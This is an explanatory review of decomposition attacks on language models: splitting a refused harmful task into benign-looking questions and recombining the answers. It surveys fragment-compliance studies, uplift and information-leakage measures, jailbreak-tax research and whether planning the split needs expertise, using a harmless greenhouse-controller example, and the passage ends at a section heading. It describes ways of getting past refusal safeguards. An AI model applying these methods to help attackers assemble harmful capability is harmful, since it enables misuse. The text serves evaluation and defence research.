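# Whether Attackers Can Recombine Split-Up AI Answers into Harmful Capability

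## What a decomposition attack is and where it might fail

A decomposition attack is a way of getting harmful help from an AI model that would refuse a direct request for it. The attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, sends them separately, and combines the answers where the model has no access to them. The targets are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which developers train to refuse help with tasks such as making weapons or breaking into computers. Researchers described the attack in 2023 and began testing it in 2024. Their experiments leave little doubt that models answer many of the separate requests, but it is much less clear how often the answers can be combined into something that works, and by what sort of attacker.

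The parent task is the whole harmful task before anyone splits it. A fragment is one of the smaller requests, or the answer to it. The planner decides how to split the parent task, and the assembler joins the answers; either can be a person or another AI model. A strong model is a capable, safety-trained model that refuses the parent task. A weak model is less capable but does not refuse the task, and the attacker typically runs it on their own computer.

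### Why a model that refuses the whole may answer the parts

Refusal training teaches a model to decline unsafe prompts. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes its usual form, in which every prompt counts as either safe or unsafe and the model should fully comply or refuse accordingly. That decision depends heavily on what the wording reveals about the sender's purpose. The OpenAI team gave o3, a refusal-trained model, two prompts that sought exactly the same technical information. It fully answered the neutrally worded prompt and refused the slightly more suspicious one.

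Much useful knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A fragment is often just a dual-use question with no stated purpose, so judging its wording better would not help much. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *LLM Censorship* that if an attacker requests the pieces in separate conversations, a filter checking one piece has no access to the others or to the plan connecting them. Given the information it has, the model may be right to answer.

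OpenAI's remedy for the brittleness, called safe-completion training, shifts the focus from the sender's intent to the content of the answer. During training, each answer gets a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product, so a plainly unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark whose prompt sets vary the intent while keeping the task roughly fixed, makes the same criticism of the refuse-or-comply approach. Scoring the answer should catch fragments that are dangerous in themselves, but it offers no obvious way to catch those whose answers become harmful only when combined.

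Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose its response as a policy for all of them. Anthropic gives people who split a harmful task into innocuous-seeming chunks as a case where this helps. It does help with the most dangerous requests, some of which warrant refusal even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. But under such a policy, Claude will answer a question that thousands of ordinary people have good reason to ask, and the rare attacker among them will get the answer too. Anthropic accepts this and tells Claude that it need not act as the last line of defence.

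Fragment compliance is the share of fragments that the strong model answers. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested biosecurity questions that safety-trained models reliably refuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 3% of the questions when it received them whole and 42% of the fragments. For GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained with safe completions, the figures were about 1% and 48%. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, found far fewer refusals. They split each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral-sounding questions, and the eight models they tested refused only 3% of the questions outright and another 7% in part. Brown's team had chosen the questions most likely to trigger refusal, which probably explains some of the gap. In both studies, models answered many fragments but still refused some, and a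 refused fragment may be the one the attacker most needed.

### The attack in four stages

Suppose a strong model refused to help design a greenhouse controller, a small computer that reads temperature, humidity and soil moisture and controls the vents, heater and water pump. A gardener who wanted one anyway would have to get through four stages.

The gardener first has to plan the split. Some fragments are easy to think of, such as which humidity sensors tolerate damp air or how a small computer can switch a pump on. Others occur only to people who have built something similar. For example, a heater that turns on below 18 degrees and off above 18 will click on and off all night, so the design needs a gap between the two thresholds. A gardener who has never met this problem will not ask about it.

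The next step is to get answers, and this is where refusals matter. The gardener asks each question in a separate conversation, and each question looks like ordinary hobby electronics.

The assembler can't just combine the answers as they are, because some of them conflict. One answer is written for a 12-volt supply and another for a 3.3-volt one. The vent program works in Celsius and the heater program in Fahrenheit. Opening the vents to cool the air also dries it, which changes how much water the plants need. The answers left this out because none of the questions were about it. The assembler has to notice these problems, decide which answer to change, and spot anything else that is wrong.

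Someone then has to use the combined answers. Building a device from a correct design still takes soldering, waterproofing and calibration, which depend partly on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and find hard to explain in words. This stage may be most of the work for a physical device, but if the whole product is a program, it can amount to running it and reading the error messages.

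*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure as an algorithm. An attacking model generates a batch of subquestions, sends them to the victim model, and adds the relevant part of each reply to its notes. It repeats this for a set number of rounds, then uses the notes to answer the original question. Because each new batch draws on the notes so far, the attacking model can improve on a mediocre first plan, so long as it can recognise what the answers have turned up. For example, if a first-round answer about vents mentions condensation, the model can ask about condensation in the second round. In the paper's tests, however, the final answer was only a choice among multiple-choice options, and nobody had to build anything.

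### Joining the answers outside the conversation

Decomposition attacks are easy to confuse with other attacks that break a request into pieces. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic study by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), describes "reconstruction attacks", in which the attacker scatters a forbidden request through one longer prompt and has the model piece it together and respond. The forbidden request and its answer are then both in a single conversation, however well the attacker disguises them.

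Defenders can look for this, and the Anthropic team observed that such attacks often became detectable once the model started responding. A monitor that read the response together with the prompt more than halved the rate at which human testers found serious vulnerabilities. Disguising requests can also make the model's answers less accurate. Two attacks of this general type lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

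In a decomposition attack, the model answers plain questions with its full ability, and no single conversation contains the whole harmful task. To detect the attack, a provider would have to compare questions across conversations and work out which ones belong together. Liao and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a harmless robotics project, whose builder might ask separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, with nothing in the wording to link the three questions. Splitting up the questions makes the attack harder to detect, but the attacker then has to combine the answers, which the model does in a reconstruction attack.

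A jailbreak, meaning any trick that gets a model to break its own rules, succeeds when the model produces forbidden text. Glukhov and colleagues call someone who attempts this a security adversary. They contrast this with an inferential adversary, who succeeds by working out forbidden knowledge from permitted answers. A model could resist every jailbreak and still help an inferential adversary. However, a log full of answered fragments does not prove that anyone inferred anything from them.

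### From Mosaic Prompts to benchmarks

The idea is older than chatbots. In Isaac Asimov's robot fiction, where built-in laws forbid robots to harm people, a murderer gets round the laws by giving several robots separate, innocent-looking jobs that together poison someone. Glukhov and colleagues (2023) cite the story as a forerunner of what they call Mosaic Prompts. They argue that any complex text *w* consists of simpler expressions *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ and a structure *S* that arranges them, so that *w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ). A model that refused every expression that could form part of something harmful would have to refuse nearly everything, down to the letters of the alphabet.

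That argument rested on principle and illustrations. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested it in experiments that paired a strong model with a weak one, and reported that the pair often succeeded where neither did alone. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* automated the questioning and introduced the name "decomposition attack". Brown's team then objected that weak models could already do most of the tasks in existing safety tests, so success on them was little evidence of what the strong model had added.

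By 2026, research on decomposition attacks had spread from chatbots to agents, which are models that use software tools to act as well as write. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) set four conditions for a fair test of an agent. The parent task must be harmful in itself, it must require a sequence of dependent steps, each step must look benign in isolation, and a weak model without safety training must be unable to do the whole task directly.

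### Two positions on what the fragments are worth

The accumulation view holds that answers to the fragments of a harmful task add up to harmful capability. Jones and colleagues argue that many malicious tasks consist of parts that are hard but benign and parts that are malicious but easy. A strong model will do the hard parts because they are benign. The attacker can leave the malicious parts to a weak model, which can do them because they are easy, and so never has to defeat a safeguard.

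The opposing view, known as the recombination bottleneck, is that attackers lack the skill to plan the split and join the answers, so the answered fragments seldom become a working result. *LLM Censorship* includes an early version of this view as a limit on its own argument. Any model will supply letters of the alphabet, which can spell out any forbidden text, but an attacker learns nothing this way because choosing and ordering the letters requires already knowing the text. Real splits are much coarser, but the example shows a trade-off. The more finely a planner cuts the parent task, the more innocent each fragment looks, and the more of the knowledge the plan itself must contain.

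Defenders of the accumulation view can reply that the user might get the structure from the model itself, a possibility the 2023 paper also mentions. Our gardener could ask what the main parts of a climate-control system are. A weak model might also do the planning, since outlining a job often takes less knowledge than doing it. It is an empirical question whether that holds for tasks that matter, and whether an assembler who could not have written the answers can at least tell when they conflict.

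Mathematics has not settled it. Liao and colleagues prove a bound on how far better models can raise the danger from joined answers:

|*R* − *R*\*| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2)

Here *R* is the probability that the joined answers from an actual model amount to a forbidden result. *R*\* is the same probability for an ideal model that has learned the patterns in its training data perfectly, *k* is the number of fragments, and Δ is how much worse, on average, the actual model predicts an answer than the ideal one does. As models improve, Δ shrinks and *R* must approach *R*\*. With five fragments, the bound is informative only when Δ is below 0.4, because above that the right-hand side exceeds 1 and every probability satisfies it. Keeping Δ that low is hard for answers several paragraphs long.

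The more important limitation for this dispute is that the theorem uses the same questions and the same method of joining the answers on both sides of its comparison. If the plan omits something essential, or the assembler joins the answers badly, then *R*\* is low and a better model only converges on that low value. The theorem therefore assumes that the plan and the joining work, which is what the recombination bottleneck puts in doubt. The paper also notes that scaling up a model "does not create harmful knowledge from nothing".

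### Which attackers the question concerns

A decomposition attack matters only if the attacker is limited in some way. Jones and colleagues observe that someone who can already do the parent task can "misuse" any model trivially, for instance by having it copy out a harmful text they wrote themselves. They name two situations where the attacker is limited. In one, the misuse has to run automatically, so a human fixes the strategy in advance and cannot step in. In the other, the models surpass humans, so no human could produce the result alone.

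Brown and colleagues include this limit in their definition of uplift, which is the gain in success over what the attacker would achieve without the AI help in question. Their attacker already has a weak model, so only success beyond what that model achieves alone counts as uplift from the strong model. Uplift can therefore shrink while danger grows, because if weak models improve enough to do a task unaided, attackers gain nothing by splitting it up for a strong model.

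An attacker can also be too limited. Someone who cannot tell a plausible plan from a useless one may collect fragments indefinitely. The cases of interest lie in between, and three kinds of attacker fall there:

- The novice has no training in the relevant field. A novice stands to gain most from the answers, but is badly placed to notice a missing fragment or a wrong one, and has no practical skill to fall back on.
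- The trained specialist knows the field, or one next to it, and lacks some part of the parent task. A chemist who cannot program is an example. For this attacker planning and joining may be routine, and a handful of answers could close the gap. The specialist also had the best chance of closing it without AI, so the uplift may be small even when the attack succeeds.
- The automated program has no person judging the pieces as they arrive. A weak model, or an unrestricted one (a model with its refusals or safety filters removed or switched off), does the planning and joining. It often runs inside an agent scaffold, software that lets a model plan, use tools, keep records and check its own work. Such a program can try again thousands of times at little cost, which helps a great deal when a computer can test the result and hardly at all when the test takes a week in a laboratory.

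## How to measure whether the recombined answers work

Fragment compliance is the easiest part of a decomposition attack to measure, but it covers only one of the four stages. An answer may be wrong or too vague to use, and even if every answer is correct, the planner may not have asked for everything the task requires. The gardener could get answers to every question about the greenhouse controller and still build one that floods the tomatoes. When Kothamasu and colleagues gave split-up tasks to seven software agents, six of them refused some part of only 5.5% to 16.6% of the tasks, but fully completed only 42.7% to 68.3%.

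### From answered fragments to uplift

End-task success is the share of parent tasks for which the final, assembled result works. Researchers have to define "works" before they measure this. They commonly list checkpoints, which are yes-or-no conditions that a finished job must meet, and count a full success only when every condition holds. An attempt that meets only some of the conditions is a partial success.

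Partial success shows how far a failed attempt got, but it can mislead as a measure of harm. A greenhouse controller might pass four of five checkpoints by reading its sensors, displaying the temperature, keeping a log and opening the vents, but if it fails the fifth, switching off the pump, the plants still drown. In the agent tests, a small unrestricted model passed 5.9% of the checkpoints but completed no tasks.

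Neither measure takes account of what the attacker could have done anyway. Uplift does, and Brown and colleagues calculate it as a difference between two success rates on the same set of tasks:

Δ = (success with the attack) − (success of the weak model alone)

In a hypothetical test, 100 parent tasks are each split into ten fragments. The strong model answers 950 of the 1,000 fragments, so fragment compliance is 95%. The assembled results work for 40 of the tasks, so end-task success is 40%. The weak model, working alone, completes 30 of the same tasks, which makes the uplift 10 percentage points. This experiment could be accurately summarized as either "95% of requests answered" or "10 points of uplift".

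The 10 points are also a net figure. The attack might have solved the 30 tasks the weak model could do by itself and 10 more. Or it might have solved 25 new tasks and failed 15 of those 30, perhaps because a long file of notes confused the model. In the second case, an attacker could try both methods on every task and finish with 55 solved, but only if they could recognise a working result. If the two rates came from separate samples of 100 tasks, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points either way, so the test could not rule out zero uplift. Using the same tasks for both usually narrows the margin, but small benchmarks still give imprecise estimates.

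Some researchers grade the individual answers, which is more informative than counting refusals and takes fewer resources than testing a finished product. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) compares openly malicious requests with the same tasks broken into benign-sounding ones. Across the models tested, the benign versions raised the average score for access to information by 1.20 points and the score for actionability, or how far someone could act on the answer, by 0.86. Claude Sonnet 4's actionability score rose from 1.25 to 2.03. These scores rate only the answers, and measuring end-task success would require someone to assemble and use them.

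### Measuring what the attacker learns

Most jailbreak tests report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model produces output that its rules forbid. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure, because an attacker can infer the answer without any forbidden output. They propose measuring how much the attacker's beliefs change. This would be hard with a person, but their attacker is a language model answering multiple-choice questions, so software can read the probability it assigns to each option.

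Let *p*₀ be the probability that the attacking model gives to the correct option before the attack, and *p*₁ the probability it gives after reading its notes on the strong model's replies. Comparing accuracy before and after would miss any change in confidence that left the top choice the same. The logarithm of *p*₁/*p*₀ does register such changes, but it gives the same score to a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as to a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, and in the second case the attacker still all but rules out the right answer. The team therefore multiplies by the final belief, and calls the result impermissible information leakage:

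IIL = *p*₁ log(*p*₁/*p*₀)

With natural logarithms, the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 now scores 1.98 and the rise from 0.001 to 0.009 scores 0.02. A rise from 0.9 to 0.99 scores only 0.09, because the attacker had little left to learn.

They tested with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They kept only the questions that an automatic safety filter flagged: 126 in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in cybersecurity. Three small models acted as attackers, and four models of roughly 70 billion parameters acted as victims, protected by filters that blocked any question or reply classified as unsafe. The attacker could ask six questions, in two rounds of three. For comparison, the team ran PAIR, a jailbreak in which one model keeps rewording a request until another answers it.

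Decomposition leaked more information than PAIR on average against all four victims. It also set off the filters less often and took less time, since the attacker often needed fewer than six questions. The advantage held even against a victim whose trainers had tried to remove the hazardous knowledge through unlearning. On its own, that victim scored 44% on the biology questions, against 82% for the original model. Failures usually came from a poor set of questions. Some referred to a computer program without including it, and others repeated the original question because it concerned a single fact and could not be split.

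These results support the claim that permitted answers can leak forbidden ones. But the formula is a flawed measure of how much an attacker gains overall, because it gives far more weight to learning than to being misled. Suppose the attack raises the belief in one correct answer from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowers the belief in another from 0.9 to 0.1. The first change scores +1.98 and the second −0.22, so the average is +0.88, even though the attacker has one right answer out of two both before and after the attack. The team's other measure, the share of initially wrong answers that became right, leaves out right answers that became wrong.

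Some of the gain could also come from the attacker's model working through smaller questions, even if the replies add nothing. Brown and colleagues tested this on their own questions by having the weak model answer its own fragments, and it scored close to guessing. They also object to WMDP as a test of misuse, because strong models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer more than 99.9% of its questions when asked directly. Glukhov's team chose questions that their filters would block, which partly meets the objection, but only for providers with filters as strict as theirs.

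Information gain also doesn't measure whether an attacker can identify the problem or apply the solution. Whoever writes a multiple-choice question has already identified the problem and put the solution among the options, so much of the planner's work is done before the attack begins. In the greenhouse case, the question would be which of four settings stops a heater from clicking on and off all night, but the gardener's difficulty was not knowing that heaters do this. Even someone who is 99% sure of the right setting may be unable to write the program that applies it.

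The approach is useful for studying recombination because it can score a whole set of answers together. The paper proves that if a safeguard treats each conversation separately and limits the expected leak from each to ε, *k* conversations can leak at most *k*ε plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. A strict limit on each answer therefore doesn't guarantee a small total leak. Tightening the limit also restricts honest users whose questions overlap with the attacker's.

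### Answers that get past a safeguard and are still wrong

Research on jailbreaks had already shown that counting answered requests can be badly misleading. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a jailbreak with a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 and got mostly vacuous or incoherent text. They suspected that many published success rates had the same problem, because a common way to grade jailbreaks was to count any reply without a refusal phrase as a success.

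Their alternative, StrongREJECT, has an AI judge decide whether the model refused and rate how specific and how convincing the reply is, with both ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

To test StrongREJECT, five paid raters scored 1,361 replies, and the median score for each reply served as the benchmark. On the same 0-to-1 scale, searching for refusal phrases gave scores that were 0.48 too high on average, while StrongREJECT's were 0.01 too high. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase search's ranking of jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the jailbreaks it ranked near the top tended to be the less useful ones. Fragment compliance likewise counts replies that aren't refusals, without measuring how useful they are.

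The team then tested whether jailbreaks make models less capable. A poor reply from a safety-trained model might just be a partial refusal, so they ran two experiments in which the models would not have refused anyway. They applied 37 jailbreaks to requests for Dolphin, an unrestricted model, and to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusal tended to lower the quality of the answers most.

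Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss with tasks that have known answers. They took 1,000 biosecurity questions from WMDP and 1,000 school arithmetic problems, together with some harder competition mathematics, and made models refuse them. Sometimes they did this with an instruction or extra training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they reworded the sums to sound sinister, so that "1 + 1" became one bomb plus one bomb. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the fraction of normal accuracy that the model loses:

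tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken)/(normal accuracy)

The second accuracy figure counts only answered questions, so refusals cannot inflate the tax. The highest tax was 92%, on mathematics. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 94% of the arithmetic problems right, and a tax that high would leave it with about 8%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. How often a jailbreak got an answer had no clear relation to how good the answers were. Two methods got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, but accuracy in that experiment fell by as much as 26%.

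PAIR, the rewording method, was among the most effective jailbreaks by StrongREJECT's scores, but Nikolić and colleagues found that it caused one of the largest drops in arithmetic accuracy. The two studies used different tasks, so their results don't strictly conflict. However, StrongREJECT rates whether an answer is specific and convincing, and a wrong calculation can be specific and convincing if its steps are neatly laid out.

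*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks reduced performance less in stronger models. The study tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using five sets of biology and science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average. Opus 4.6, given the most time to think, lost 7.7%, and the strongest jailbreak reduced its performance by only 2%. Losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Nikolić's team had earlier found no such benefit from size across three versions of Llama 3.1, but the newer study is the better guide to current systems because it covers more recent models and more jailbreaks. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, the average loss was 40%, so the small loss on exam questions may not apply to longer tasks.

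### Whether the same losses affect split-up tasks

There is little reason to expect a jailbreak tax on the fragments themselves, because they are plain questions with no added jailbreak text and no disguise to decode. Zhu and colleagues found that this tax grew with the amount of text a jailbreak added to the question, and that weaker models often failed because they could not decode a disguised request.

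Splitting has a different drawback when a weaker model has to turn the separate answers into a result. To isolate it, Brown and colleagues used WMDP questions that GPT-4.1 was willing to answer directly, and found that accuracy was lower when they split the questions than when they asked them whole. They also found that splitting into more parts helped when the strong model would otherwise refuse. Splitting therefore lets an attacker get around refusals, but loses some of the strong model's ability.

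Researchers could measure this loss as they do the jailbreak tax, by comparing the attack with an unrestricted version of the strong model doing the whole task. If that version completed 80 of the 100 invented tasks, the attack's 40 successes would mean that splitting had lost half of the available ability. Uplift would still be 10 points, since it compares the attack with the weak model. Few outsiders can make the comparison with an unrestricted model, because developers seldom share such versions of their best models. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access for this purpose.

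### Ways of grading the final result

Every figure for end-task success depends on how someone decided that the result worked. Each of the usual methods can err in either direction:

| Method | Why success may look too high | Why success may look too low |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The solution is among the options, and a guess between four is right a quarter of the time | A workable answer that is not on the list earns nothing |
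| AI judge | Fluent, detailed text can score well when it is wrong | A judge trained to spot offensive language may overlook plain technical help |
| Executable test | The test system may lack the defences and oddities of a real one | The test may fail a result that an attacker could repair in minutes |
| Expert marking | A plan can read well and fail in practice | An expert may deduct marks for gaps that a competent maker would fill |
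| Physical outcome | A harmless substitute task may be easier than the harmful one | Participants may run out of time that a real attacker would have |

For multiple choice, errors mostly make the attacker look more capable, for the same reasons as with information gain. An AI judge's errors are harder to predict. When Souly and colleagues compared automatic graders, most of the older ones scored answers too high, but OpenAI's moderation filter, which checks for prohibited content, scored them 0.16 too low. Agreement with human raters is reassuring only if the humans can tell a good answer from a bad one. Souly and colleagues made sure of this in StrongREJECT by choosing questions that anyone with internet access could answer within an hour. On a task that needs years of training, the raters and the judge may both know too little, which Nikolić and colleagues give as a reason for using math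 problems.

Executable tests are the best of these methods when the product is software, because they check whether the program runs and does its job, regardless of how convincing it looks. They don't cover some things an attacker might need, such as a persuasive email. Kothamasu and colleagues settled 74.9% of their checkpoints by fixed rules alone and used an AI judge for at least part of the rest.

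No comparable test exists for a weapon, because running it would mean building the weapon. Researchers can instead ask experts to grade a written plan, or ask people to carry out a harmless task that needs similar skills. Grading a plan tests the first three stages of the attack but not the fourth, which is carrying out the plan. A practical task includes the fourth stage, but its result applies to the weapon only if the task is difficult in the same ways as building the weapon.

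### Choosing the baseline

The size of the uplift depends as much on the baseline as on the attack. Suppose that in the invented test a person with no help completes 5 tasks, a person with a search engine completes 20, and the weak model, which is freely available online, completes 30. The attack's 40 successes are then an uplift of 35, 20 or 10 points. The first figure measures the effect of having any assistance at all, and the second measures what AI adds to a search engine. A developer who wants to know what its own model contributes needs the third, because attackers would still have the free model if the developer blocked its own.

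The older safety tests that Brown and colleagues criticised as too easy cannot show uplift of the third kind, and neither can StrongREJECT's questions, by design. A high score on them shows that a jailbroken model gives useful answers, but the attacker could have found those answers online in an hour.

Even among open models, which anyone can download and run, the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Brown's team used its own biology questions to measure how much GPT-5 improved the scores of several large open models. Qwen3-235B got 73% right both alone and with GPT-5 answering the fragments, so the uplift was zero. The uplift was 10 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 37 points for Llama 3.1 405B, but Llama scored only 34% alone, partly because it refused some of the questions. An attacker could remove those refusals with modest retraining, so part of the 37 points reflects refusals rather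 than a lack of ability. For an attacker who can run the best open model, the zero uplift on these questions is the more informative result.

A fair comparison also gives both sides the same time and number of attempts. If an attacker can ask a strong model a dozen questions while the weak model gets one try, some of the difference in success is due to the extra effort. But speed can also be a form of uplift. Brown's team points out that an attacker with an exact copy of a company's model would still benefit from the company's faster computers. Comparing success rates would miss that benefit unless the test had a time limit.

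In tests with human participants, the baseline is a group of people, who may improve with practice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, proposes a two-day test for people who are not specialists. The test compares the plans of a group that has a model from the start with those of people who have none. The difference is "generative uplift", the help a model gives in making a plan from scratch. Another group plans without a model on the first day and revises with one on the second. The improvement is "revisionist uplift", but part of it may come from having a second day to think. Adding a group that revises its plans without a model would make it possible to measure that part.

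## Whether splitting the task well requires the missing expertise

A decomposition attack can fail before the strong model has answered anything, because the planner may not know what to ask. Defenders of the recombination bottleneck can argue that this will happen to most attackers:

1. A useful split names every necessary part of the parent task.
2. Naming the parts requires understanding the task.
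3. The attacker lacks that understanding, or they would not need the model.
4. So the attacker's split will miss parts.

This argument applies to the gardener who doesn't know to ask about the gap between a heater's two thresholds. But each of its premises is true of only some tasks and attackers. If the premises were always true, decomposition attacks would mostly help people who hardly needed them.

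### Knowing what to ask and knowing the answers

The second premise treats knowing how to split a question and knowing how to answer its parts as the same kind of knowledge. To find out which of two footballers is older, someone has to find each player's age and compare them. Writing that plan requires an understanding of the question but no knowledge of football. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Divide-or-Conquer?* to explain why they expected splitting questions to be easier for a small model to learn than answering them.

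They tested the idea with GPT-3.5 as the teacher and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, as the student. One copy of the student learned from subquestions that GPT-3.5 had written, and another learned from its answers. Each copy then did the stage it had learned, writing subquestions or answering them, while GPT-3.5 did the other. On DROP, a set of questions about short texts, GPT-3.5 scored 55.7 out of 100 when it did both stages. The score barely changed, to 55.2, when the student wrote the subquestions, but fell to 13.4 when the student answered them.

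Without training, the student model split questions poorly. GPT-3.5 scored 47.1 with the student's subquestions, barely above the 46.5 it scored with no split. For a question about how many field goals two teams kicked in the first half of a game, the untrained student produced subquestions about which teams had played and who was leading at the end. Wu and colleagues suggest that skill in splitting questions is hard to acquire but easy to pass on, much as a law of physics is harder to discover than to learn in class.

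A planner may therefore need much less knowledge than the second premise implies. However, the questions in DROP nearly list their own parts. The one about field goals mentions both teams, the half and what to count, and the text supplies the rest. A request for a greenhouse controller does not mention the gap between thresholds. The planner needs some experience of heaters to name that part, and practice at splitting other questions would not necessarily provide that experience.

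Poor planning also lowers performance a lot when the task is to act rather than answer a question. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of models on 84 harmless office tasks, such as updating a rent payment or finding a restaurant. One model planned the steps and the other carried them out. A weak planner lowered performance more than a weak executor did. The planner also needed a record of earlier steps, while giving the executor one made no difference. This suggests that much of a planner's work is revising the plan as results come in.

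Still, the most capable model isn't necessarily the best planner. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tested three models in every combination of planner and executor on 158 difficult web tasks, and mixed pairs generally did better than one model in both roles. Planning and carrying out a plan seem to be partly separate abilities, so a weak model that can't answer the fragments might still choose them adequately.

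### Whether the plan has to be complete

The first premise is too strict. A strong model that explains how to control a heater may mention the gap between thresholds unprompted. The attacker can also read the first batch of answers and ask follow-up questions about them, which is how the attacking model in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* works. The assembler may also know about heaters. A necessary part is lost only if nobody supplies it at any stage. That can still happen easily, because a planner who doesn't know a part exists won't notice that it's missing.

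The plan doesn't have to match an expert's either. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that writes short programs from examples of what they should do. A planner predicts what the next step should produce, and a second model, the solver, writes code to produce it. In one task, the program must turn the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. The reference solution subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive results and doubles them, so its first step outputs [7, −1, 2, −2, −1].

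Researchers usually train such planners to imitate the reference steps, but a planner trained this way can propose a split that looks sensible and still includes an impossible step. In the team's example, the planner predicts [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] for the first step. Three of the five numbers are right, but no available operation can turn one of the 1s into 0 and the other into −1.

The team trained a second planner that also received feedback on how well the solver could work from each predicted step. Its steps matched the reference steps less often, but the solver succeeded more often with them. The solver even completed some tasks that it had failed when given the reference steps, and fewer than 2% of those solutions matched the reference program. The best split thus depends on the solver, and it is not always the one an expert would choose.

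The finding gives attackers only limited help, because the researchers needed the correct program for every training task in order to give feedback. The planner solved fewer than 20% of the test tasks when they kept the feedback but stopped training it on the reference steps. An attacker who cannot do the parent task has no correct solution to compare with, although they could train a planner on harmless tasks that do have solutions.

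### Which tasks split cleanly

Research on factored cognition also bears on this problem. Factored cognition means dividing complex thinking into small pieces that people or machines can work on without knowing the whole. Safety researchers hoped it would let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Like the workers in factored cognition experiments, the strong model in a decomposition attack receives pieces of a task without the rest.

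The nonprofit Ought ran experiments of this kind with human participants. It built one web app in which people broke questions into further questions, and another to see how they would divide the work if they could choose their own method (Ought 2018). *What we do and why* (Ought 2019) reports that splitting a task of any interesting complexity produced an extremely large tree of smaller tasks. Ought therefore switched from having people produce answers to having them judge answers.

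In the new experiments, a judge had to work out what a music review said about an album, but could read at most 650 characters, never the full text. Two experts who had read the whole review offered competing answers, and one was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each went to another judge who faced the same problem on a smaller scale. One tree of questions grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, and 22 people worked on it for more than two months without reaching an answer.

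Ought had expected participants to find good ways of splitting the questions as they tried to win. They did not, and Ought's own staff found it hard to devise any. Ought concluded that a few people needed to spend concentrated time on the problem, and that a background in probability and logic helped. A music review requires no specialist knowledge, so the participants already had the understanding that the second premise calls for, but they still found it hard to plan how to split the questions. This suggests that expertise in a subject may not be enough to split a task well.

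People also found it hard to judge pieces in isolation. In a later experiment, Ought showed each participant one step of a short argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps. The method caught some bad arguments, but participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, even when the argument had five steps or fewer. Ought ended these experiments in late 2019.

These results probably overstate the difficulty for an attacker. Ought deliberately limited the information its participants had and included an expert who lied to them. An attacker using a strong model faces no such limits. The model can produce pages in reply to one question and can supply a good deal of background on the subject, so the attacker can split the task into five or ten large pieces instead of hundreds of small ones.

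Some tasks split well, even with models that are now very old. By having GPT-3 work in steps, EleutherAI, a research group, got it to solve arithmetic problems it could not solve in one go. Arithmetic is easy to split because fixed rules specify every step and how to join the results. Questions that chain several facts together are also fairly easy to split. Ought built a system with GPT-2, a much weaker model, that split questions such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded most recently, looked up the parts, and answered about 30% of the questions correctly. The system was worse at splitting estimation problems, such as how much all the world's beards weigh, and matched people's steps only 15% of the time.

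*Lifeworld Analysis*, a paper about how everyday surroundings simplify activity, cites two older ideas that help explain the difference. The economist Herbert Simon argued that complex systems have to be "nearly decomposable", like a building whose walls limit how much people in one room disturb those in the next. The computer scientist Gerald Sussman studied programs that stacked blocks and classified the bugs that arise when work on one subtask interferes with another. The paper argues that many everyday tasks split well, partly because people keep tools and materials for different jobs in different places.

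By this standard, the greenhouse controller is a mixed case. The choice of humidity sensor has little to do with how the pump is wired, and a beginner could list both after looking at a photograph of a finished device. But the vents and the watering affect each other through the humidity of the air, and a list of components would not show that interaction. If other tasks are similar, a planner without expertise will often name most of the parts but miss how they interact. The missing-expertise argument is therefore stronger for tasks that depend more on such interactions.

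### Early tests with human and model planners

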